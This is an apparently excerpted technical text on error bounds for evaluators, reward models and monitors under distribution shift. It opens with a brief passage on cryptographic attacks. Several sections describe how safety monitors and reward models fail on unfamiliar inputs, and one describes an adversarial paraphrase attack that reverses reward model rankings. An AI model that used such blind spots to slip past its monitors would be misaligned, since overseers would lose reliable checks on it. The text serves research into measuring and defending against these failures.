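Particular cryptographic systems are in more doubt than the general assumptions. Researchers in Bochum have built on the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, the problem that protects much of today's encryption, in less than exponential time. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, adds that the result describes how the running time grows as keys get larger, not how much computation an attack on current key sizes would take, and that nobody has publicly recovered a key with it. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators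 of national security systems to replace their encryption at once. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), but nobody has published the details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), while British officials saw "no immediate threat".

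RSA matters here because Ball and colleagues cite a time-lock puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can skip most of the squaring, so a fast method of factoring would make this puzzle quick to solve. The theorems would still hold, since they require only that some time-lock puzzle exists, but there would be less reason to believe that one does.

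## Error bounds when deployment inputs differ from training inputs

A short calculation gives a number of labels sufficient to guarantee low average error on inputs from the training distribution $P$. Extending this guarantee to a different deployment distribution $Q$ requires further assumptions, some of which can't be checked without labels for deployment inputs.

### Finite classes of evaluators

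Suppose training chooses from a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate evaluators, one of the candidates is correct on every input, and the labels contain no mistakes. Training returns some candidate that fits all $n$ labels. This goes wrong if a bad candidate, one with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ under $P$, happens to fit them too. A bad candidate matches one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it matches $n$ independent ones with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad candidates, and the probability that any of them fits every label is therefore at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. That is no more than $\delta$ if

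$$n \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the number of labels that guarantees an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

| Class of candidates | Size of the class | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's possible dose limits, 0 to 1,000 mg | 1,001 | 991 |
| A million rules | $10^6$ | 1,682 |
| Every rule that fits in 1,000 bits | about $10^{301}$ | 69,615 |
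| Every setting of 4 billion 16-bit weights | $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | about $4 \times 10^{12}$ |

The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The pharmacy's guard model needs 991 labels whether customers can phrase their requests in a thousand ways or in $10^{5000}$, so infinitely many possible inputs do not by themselves prevent generalisation. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so a thousand times as many candidates adds 691 labels.

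The number of labels required does depend on the number of possible inputs if the class of rules is unrestricted. With $N$ possible inputs, the class then contains all $2^N$ rules, and the formula gives about $69N$ labels, many more than there are inputs.

Real labels contain mistakes, and usually no candidate is perfect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, covers this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $h$ satisfies

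$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ is the error rate on the training labels. Bringing the square root down to one percentage point for a million candidates takes about 84,000 labels instead of 1,682.

A reward model's weights vary continuously, so the class of reward functions it can represent is normally infinite, and counting candidates no longer works. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) replace the count with the class's alignment dimension. They study a simplified setting where every response is either good or bad and the learner must pick a good one from several that a language model generated. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list of prompts, each with two responses, for which the class contains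 a reward function for every possible way of calling one response in each pair good and the other bad. The class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. For example, the class of reward functions that accept a response exactly when it is below some length limit has dimension 0, because none of them accepts the longer of two responses and rejects the shorter. A learner can therefore pick the shortest response without seeing any labels. The class of all reward functions on an infinite set of prompts has infinite dimension.

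### Density ratios

Now let the evaluator meet inputs from $Q$, and assume covariate shift, so that the correct verdict $f^*(x)$ on each input stays the same. If $C$ is the largest value of the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \sum_{x:\, f(x) \ne f^*(x)} P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; C \sum_{x:\, f(x) \ne f^*(x)} P(x) = C\,\mathrm{err}_P(f)$$

Suppose conversations of more than 50 turns make up 1% of the training data and 40% of deployment, and nothing else changes. Then $C$ is 40, and an evaluator with an error rate of 0.1% in training has an error rate of at most 4% in deployment. The rate reaches 4% if all the evaluator's mistakes are on long conversations.

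If $Q$ contains an input that $P$ never produces, the ratio there is infinite and the bound is useless. This is not a defect of the proof, because labels from $P$ give no evidence about such an input unless something else connects it to the familiar ones. A developer can limit the damage by counting as wrong every input whose ratio exceeds some chosen $C$:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \le C\,\mathrm{err}_P(f) + Q\big(\text{ratio above } C\big)$$

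If 3% of deployment sessions use tools absent from training, and the ratio is at most 40 for the rest, the bound is 7%.

For text, though, ratios compound with length. If a new language model is up to 10% more likely than the old one to choose a given token at each step, a particular 100-token response can be almost 14,000 times as likely, and a 1,000-token response $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ times as likely. Some procedures limit the ratio. For example, choosing the best of $n$ responses makes no response more than $n$ times as likely. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that, with scores between 0 and $R$, the response probabilities that maximise score minus penalty are within a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ of the original ones.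 That factor is 148 when $R/\beta$ is 5, but 485 million when it is 20.

### A divergence that the evaluators themselves define

The density ratio counts every difference between $P$ and $Q$, including differences that could never affect a verdict. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a measure that depends on the class of evaluators. Their bound holds for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$:

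$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

| Term | What it measures | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ | The evaluator's error rate under $P$ | Labelled training inputs |
| $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$ | The largest change, from $P$ to $Q$, in how often two evaluators in the class disagree | Unlabelled inputs from both |
| $\lambda$ | The lowest sum of error rates under $P$ and $Q$ that a single evaluator in the class achieves | Labels from both |

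To prove it, let $h^*$ be the evaluator that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q(h \ne h^*) \le \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) + \Pr_P(h \ne h^*) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q)$$

Wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P(h \ne h^*)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_P(h^*)$. Adding the inequalities gives the bound.

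A developer estimates the divergence $d$ by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. Each allowed classifier marks exactly the inputs on which some two evaluators in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. If the best of these classifiers has balanced accuracy $A$, then $\tfrac12 d = 2A - 1$. Half the divergence is therefore the total variation distance from the leak experiments, restricted to differences that these classifiers can detect. Because of this restriction, the bound can stay finite, and even small, when $Q$ consists entirely of inputs that $P$ never produces.

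In practice, it is hard to get a useful number from this bound. If the training error is 1%, $\lambda$ is 2%, and the classifier separates training inputs from deployment inputs with a balanced accuracy of 60%, the bound is 23%. If the classifier separates them perfectly, as it might when deployment brings much longer inputs or new tools, the bound exceeds 100% regardless of the evaluator's training error. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable for most hypothesis classes, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, and using a less accurate one underestimates the divergence.

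Estimating the divergence from samples adds an allowance for chance. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each source it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of verdicts. For a linear probe on activation vectors of 1,000 numbers, $v$ is 1,001. A million inputs from each source then give an allowance of 68 percentage points, and getting it down to 5 points takes about 257 million.

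No amount of unlabelled data reveals $\lambda$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the difficulty extends beyond any one bound. Without deployment labels, no learning algorithm can guarantee success if the only assumptions are covariate shift and a small divergence, or covariate shift and a small $\lambda$. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to a toy monitor that flags every conversation above some length. The training conversations are all acceptable and have 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 1,999 words. The deployment conversations have 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2,000 words, and all are unsafe. Any range of lengths contains almost the same share of each set, so half the divergence is 0.001. No conversation occurs in both sets, so the labels are consistent with covariate shift. But a monitor that makes no mistakes in training must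 set its limit at 1,999 words or more, and it then misses at least 99.9% of the unsafe conversations. The bound allows for this error only because $\lambda$ is 0.999.

The example is contrived, since harm doesn't depend on whether a word count is even. Developers who assume that $\lambda$ is small rely on this kind of knowledge about the task. The same paper shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs, can greatly improve performance on one task and seriously worsen it on another, even when the two tasks can't be told apart without deployment labels. An evaluator that can abstain can obtain a guarantee in other ways.

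### Linear reward models and coverage

More structure gives more specific bounds. Suppose a reward model describes each prompt and response by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi$, and its score is the weighted sum $\hat\theta^\top\phi$. Suppose also that the correct score is $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. The error in the weights is $e = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, and the error in the score is $e^\top\phi$. Define the feature covariance matrix (without subtracting the means) as

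$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi\phi^\top]$$

The mean squared score error under $P$ is then $\mathbb{E}_P[(e^\top\phi)^2] = e^\top\Sigma e$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the score error on any input, familiar or not, is

$$|e^\top\phi| = \big|(\Sigma^{1/2}e)^\top(\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi)\big| \le \sqrt{e^\top\Sigma e}\;\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So the typical error in training grows by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, which anyone can compute without a label. The largest value of this factor over all inputs is the coverage coefficient $D$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, define it for any class of reward functions: $D^2$ is the smallest number such that, for any two functions in the class, their squared difference on any input is at most $D^2$ times their mean squared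 difference on the data.

Take a coding assistant and two features. One is $+1$ if the response does what the user asked and $-1$ if it does not, each half the time. The other is 1 if the response contains a command that deletes files, which happens in one response in 10,000 regardless of the first feature, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

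The factor is 1 along the first feature and $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ along the second. A reward model can overrate every response that deletes files by 5 points and still have a typical training error of only 0.05, because $\sqrt{5^2 \times 0.0001} = 0.05$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 5-point gap means that the higher-scoring response is preferred with a probability of more than 99%.

Labelling a different set of responses can reduce this factor. If half of the labelled responses contained a deletion command, the factor for a response with one would fall from 100 to about 1.7. Zhao and colleagues note that, in general, some way of collecting data reduces $D^2$ to the order of $d$, the number of features. With preference labels, the same derivation applies to the difference between the two responses' features, because comparisons do not determine each prompt's offset.

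Unlike the density ratio, the coverage coefficient can be finite for inputs that $P$ never produces. If the second feature counted deletion commands and no training response had two, the factor for a response with two would be about 200. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a related coefficient, which compares average squared score errors on the ideal language model's responses and on the labelled ones. It combines this with the finite-class bound: for a language model chosen from a finite class $\Pi$, the distance from the ideal model is at most a constant times

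$$C_\Pi\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $C_\Pi$ is the coefficient. A hundredfold increase in $C_\Pi$ takes a hundred times as many labels to offset.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, give a version for a finite set of labels. They fit the weights by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and lower each score by a margin for uncertainty. With high probability, the result underestimates the true reward by no more than

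$$2\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \Lambda = \rho I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

for all inputs at once. Here $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, the sum runs over the labelled examples, and $\alpha$ depends on the noise and grows slowly with the number of labels. In the coding example, with $\rho = 1$ and 10,000 labels of which one is for a response that deletes files, the square root is 0.01 along the first feature and 0.71 along the second. A hundred more labels for responses with deletions would reduce 0.71 to 0.10. Zhang and colleagues use this quantity to choose which examples to label next, and favour those from which an agent can reach states that seem valuable.

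The bound holds only if the features record everything the correct score depends on, and the calculation does not show when they miss something. For the agent monitor that counted calls to familiar tools, a session with only new tools has $\phi = 0$, so the factor is also zero. A linear model on those counts alone would therefore assign zero uncertainty to the least familiar session.

### Why the bounds are loose for large networks

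In the last row of the first table, a network with 4 billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that, with a million labels, the square root in the Hoeffding bound is about 149, or an error rate of 14,900%. Such a bound is called vacuous because guessing already does better. The bound has to hold for every setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training labels and get everything else wrong, even though training may never come near those settings.

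Other measures of a network's complexity can give looser bounds. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) used the size of the weights to bound the error rates of two image classifiers. The bounds were $3 \times 10^8$% and $4 \times 10^{21}$%, while the classifiers' error rates on test images were 0.5% and 5.8%, respectively.

Most bounds that give useful numbers rely on compression. The proof for finite classes gives every candidate the same share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The proof also works with unequal shares, so a candidate that takes $K$ bits to describe can have a share of roughly $2^{-K}$. The penalty for a candidate then depends on the length of its description instead of the size of the class.

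Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a language model with 4 billion weights, which they trained on tasks with automatic checks. The original model existed before the training data entered the calculation, so the description only has to cover the change to it. They trained a larger update as a teacher, then a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The finished updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. With about 440,000 to 2.5 million prompts per task, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a main penalty of 7.7 points, and sampling adds about three more. The students kept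 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance. A standard method of training small updates gave vacuous bounds even at its smallest setting.

These guarantees are for a model that solves tasks, but they would also apply to an evaluator, because the argument needs only a bounded score on each input. The nearest existing result is for text classifiers. Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. For each model, they trained a compressed substitute of about two kilobytes, bounded its error, and added a bound on how much it differs from the original on unlabelled reviews. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the guaranteed upper bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the measured losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The original models needed no modification. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural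 Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for the much larger LLaMA 2 holds for a version compressed to 2 bits per weight and not necessarily for the original.

Some non-vacuous bounds are only slightly below the error of random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds language models' error in predicting text, measured in bits. For the small version of GPT-2, the bound was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and 7.37 for the model's actual error. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous because random guessing does better.

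*VRM* (2026) derives a bound on how often a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order. The bound applies to new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs.

The penalty is smaller for small evaluators. A probe with 1,000 weights, each rounded to one of five values, takes about 2,300 bits to describe, so 100,000 labels would give a penalty of 9 points. For a language model that monitors by following written instructions, the candidates are the possible instructions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that this class is also enormous if any string of tokens counts as an instruction. With 1,000 labels and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, searching over all 50-token prompts gives a penalty of 54 points. With the same labels, picking the best of 20 prompts written in advance gives a penalty of 5.5 points.

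A held-out test set is usually an easier way to get a guarantee. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 responses each, the penalty in the setting of Zhu and colleagues would be about 2.4 points, regardless of the model's size. Bazinet and colleagues also got the tightest bounds for their image classifiers by training a stand-in model on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest. Bounds from training data are more useful for explaining why large models generalise than for certifying a particular model.

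None of these guarantees holds on a new distribution without new labels. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three subjects, but had to use labelled prompts from the new subject. The size of the model's description then drops out of the formula, which leaves an ordinary test. All twelve guarantees were non-vacuous, and nine were above the original model's accuracy. The worst was 4 points below it, for a student trained to write database queries and tested on mathematics. Automatic checks supplied the labels for all of these tests. Reward models and monitors mostly judge work that can't be checked automatically, so people would have to label the deployment inputs.

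## How reward models score unfamiliar prompts and responses

If researchers have labels for inputs from a second distribution, they can measure a reward model's errors there instead of bounding them. Most such tests use pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

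Inputs can be unfamiliar in three ways. The prompts may be new while the responses are of a familiar kind. The responses may come from a different language model, or have a different style, while the prompts stay the same. Or the whole domain may change, say from chat to mathematics, which usually changes the prompts, the responses and the standard for a good answer. In early measurements from 2023, Will LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses both lowered accuracy, and that unfamiliar responses lowered it more. Reward models now train on far more data, but small changes in a response's wording can still reverse their rankings.

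### New prompts for the same responses

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) isolated the effect of the prompt by holding the responses fixed. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 questions, in styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that only that response suited. For example, a terse, formal explanation of armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

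Each response is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The strongest purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of pairs right and picked the best of four 49.2% of the time. Size did not help much, as a general language model with 235 billion parameters, which had to rank all four responses at once, scored 69.8% and 49.3%.

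Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings 58% of the time, and the large language model did so 16% of the time. Consistency means little without accuracy, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses. The "right" response is the one for which a model wrote the prompt, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable choices.

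The results also give a rough idea of how much two common remedies help. One is more, and more varied, training data. The first Skywork reward model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, got 64.7% of the RMGAP pairs right. Its successor, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but trained on 26 million pairs, got 68.0%. The other remedy is a multi-objective head, which scores several attributes of a response, such as correctness and verbosity, before combining them. URM, which has such a head and is built on the same Llama model, got 67.3%. These models differ in other ways too, so the gains may have other causes. A multi-objective head can record that a response is long without treating it as good, but a fixed weight on verbosity can't favour both the terse definition for the lawyer and the long one for the teenagers.

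### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model can also supply a score without a separate output for it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained model's own token probabilities then define a reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model, and one with a separate output an explicit reward model. The two scores are

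$$r_{\text{ex}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{im}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation, the activation vector the language model computes from the prompt and response, and $u$ is a learned weight vector called the linear head. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the trained model assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigned to it before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Both types can start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same data, but earlier studies had found that implicit reward models generalise worse.

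To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. They assumed that training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations alone. For an explicit reward model, a step of size $\eta$ on the pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta r_{\text{ex}}(x',y') = \eta g\, h_{x',y'}^\top\big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

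where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The words of the response enter only through its hidden representation. If the language model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", then training on "Yes" raises the score of "Sure".

For an implicit reward model, the last layer is a matrix with one row $U_v$ for each token $v$, and the probability of $v$ is proportional to $e^{U_v^\top h_x}$. Suppose every training response is a single token. In the difference between two rewards, the normalising constants cancel:

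$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{im}}(x,y^-) = \beta\,(U_{y^+} - U_{y^-})^\top h_x - \text{constant}$$

Only the rows for $y^+$ and $y^-$ appear, so the training step changes only those rows. Any amount of training on "Yes" over "No" leaves the rows for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, so their rewards stay equal. The implicit model therefore scores exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never occurred as training responses, counting ties as half right. An explicit model can get all such pairs right if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones in the same direction as in training.

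With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. The change in its reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Take a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the chosen training response. Let $q$ and $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities at their respective positions. The weight on this pair is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

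and it multiplies the similarity of the two hidden representations. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "good" and "great" a probability of 45% each. If both responses use "good", $\rho$ is about $+0.5$. If the training response uses "good" and the new one "great", $\rho$ is about $-0.5$. Raising the reward of a response can thus lower the reward of its paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in a small experiment. They took prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher, starting from four small language models. Both types were perfect on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were correct about 2% of the time. Training adjusted all the weights,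 so the effect does not depend on the assumption of fixed representations.

They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. One set of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses, and another from RewardMATH, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. To test the chat models on a change of wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. To test them on a change of domain, they used mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, they used a different set of mathematics problems as the change of wording, and chat and code as the change of domain. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

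| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better on new wording, as the theory predicts. But implicit models trained on chat scored ten points higher than explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. After training on mathematics, neither type did much better than guessing on chat and code. A developer who expects new domains more than new wording therefore can't choose between the types on the theory alone. In the RMGAP tests, where both wording and prompts vary, an explicit model from the Tulu 3 family got 62.7% of pairs right and the family's DPO model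 got 55.4%.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them, which is often harder. This contradicts a rival explanation, that the model has to learn both. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 3 and the original model produced a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained model need produce one no more than three times in a trillion. They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks (98.0% for explicit models), but never generated a correct one.

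### Rewrites chosen to reverse a verdict

Explicit reward models also lose accuracy when the wording changes, and they can lose far more when an adversary chooses the wording. The attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly and uses gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affect the score. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those positions without changing its meaning. These steps repeat until the reward model reverses its ranking, up to a maximum of 15 times.

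On a harmlessness test set, a search for paraphrases that exploit the model's weak points flipped 41% of the pairs that the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had ranked correctly. The model had ranked only 61.9% of all pairs correctly before the search, so it was right both before and after on about 37%. Flip rates for three other reward models ranged from 31% to 53%. Random paraphrases would flip far fewer pairs than these targeted ones. Appending a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one flipped 27% to 76% of pairs, though a sentence such as "This response may be harmful" arguably adds information as well as changing the wording.

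The study then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set (here 16,384), to look for signs of the rewriting inside the reward models. For the Llama model, a small classifier given these features distinguished flipped paraphrases from original pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one given the raw activations. The first classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

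*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also proposes a remedy that does not change the reward model's weights. It adds a learned correction, based on the sparse features, to the score. For the Llama model, this restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs that appended phrases had flipped, but in only 20.5% of those that paraphrases had flipped. The rate for appended phrases fell to 68.7% when the phrases were unlike those used to fit the correction. The correction therefore works best when the disturbance is a recognisable phrase, which a developer could also filter out by simpler means.

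### Shortcuts in the training data

Some sensitivity to style comes from the preference data. If one language model wrote most of the responses that annotators preferred, a reward model can fit many labels by recognising that model's style. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts by comparing how a reward model scores a pair of responses when the pair is in its training data and when it is not.

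They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters 25 times on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from five. For each pair they computed

$$\text{memorisation} = \overline{p}_{\text{seen}} - \overline{p}_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $\overline{p}$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A pair with 0.95 when seen and 0.40 when unseen has a memorisation of 0.55. Verhoeven and colleagues then used 84 features of the responses, together with information about the annotators and the models that wrote the responses, to predict these quantities.

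In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each response. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from generally popular models, and did badly on unseen pairs where the annotator had preferred a less popular one. They could get such pairs right mainly by memorising them. In the other dataset, Community, all the responses to a prompt came from the same model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They did markedly worse there on unseen pairs from people with at most secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

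The reward models also applied two rules of thumb too widely: that longer responses are better, and that complying with a request is better than refusing. They had to memorise cases where a short answer or a refusal was right. Much of their memorisation was of pairs where the annotator had a strong preference, although an efficient learner would get those right from general rules and memorise only the hard cases. All of these findings are associations, and each estimate comes from only five held-out runs, so they don't prove that any particular feature causes the reward model's errors. A larger model from the same family gave similar results.

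Shortcuts based on style are a particular problem when a new type of language model appears. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, and developers use it to guide a language model through a long problem. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested this guidance on seven language models. It helped mathematical models that write out a standard solution, but reasoning models, which check and revise their own work at length, did no better with it and sometimes did worse. In the process reward model they examined, 80% of the features they had linked to reasoning responded to formatting such as white space and punctuation.

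Process reward models can generalise to new material, however. *DC-W2S* (2026) describes one for biology questions that also worked with a different language model and on a task about biological pathways outside its training domain. It did better on the new task when trained on 100,000 labels, selected to exclude those that were probably wrong, than when trained on the full set. Adding data therefore does not always improve generalisation, particularly if the labels come from a weak source.

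### From one preference dataset to another

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from labels supplied by a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models trained this way still work on other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training each model on one dataset and testing it on all three in the same group.

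The table shows pairwise accuracy for Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The weak teacher has 1 billion parameters and the other models have 8 billion. In the last row, each score comes from a separate model trained on the original labels of the dataset it was tested on.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
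| Student with the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with the teacher's labels and anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Model with original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Model with the test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels were only part of the reason, since a student trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels scored only 61.0% there. Averaged over all transfers between datasets, the ordinary student scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Training the student on the original labels of its training dataset, instead of weak labels, still left a gap of 5.2 points.

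These datasets differ in several ways at once. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The longer response is preferred in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets but in 34% to 43% in the harmlessness ones. A reward model that had learned to favour length would do worse than chance on the harmlessness datasets. The labellers also followed different standards. People compared the responses in Anthropic Helpful, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Concept shift therefore probably accounts for part of the 5.2 points. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot separate these causes.

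Their remedy, anchoring, addresses another possible cause, which is that training on one dataset damages general-purpose representations. It adds a loss penalty that grows as the student's hidden representations move away from those of the original language model. Anchoring increased training time by 14% and raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored only 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. Averaged over all transfers, anchoring reduced the shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, so it removed most of the loss due to weak labels but almost none of the loss due to the change of dataset.

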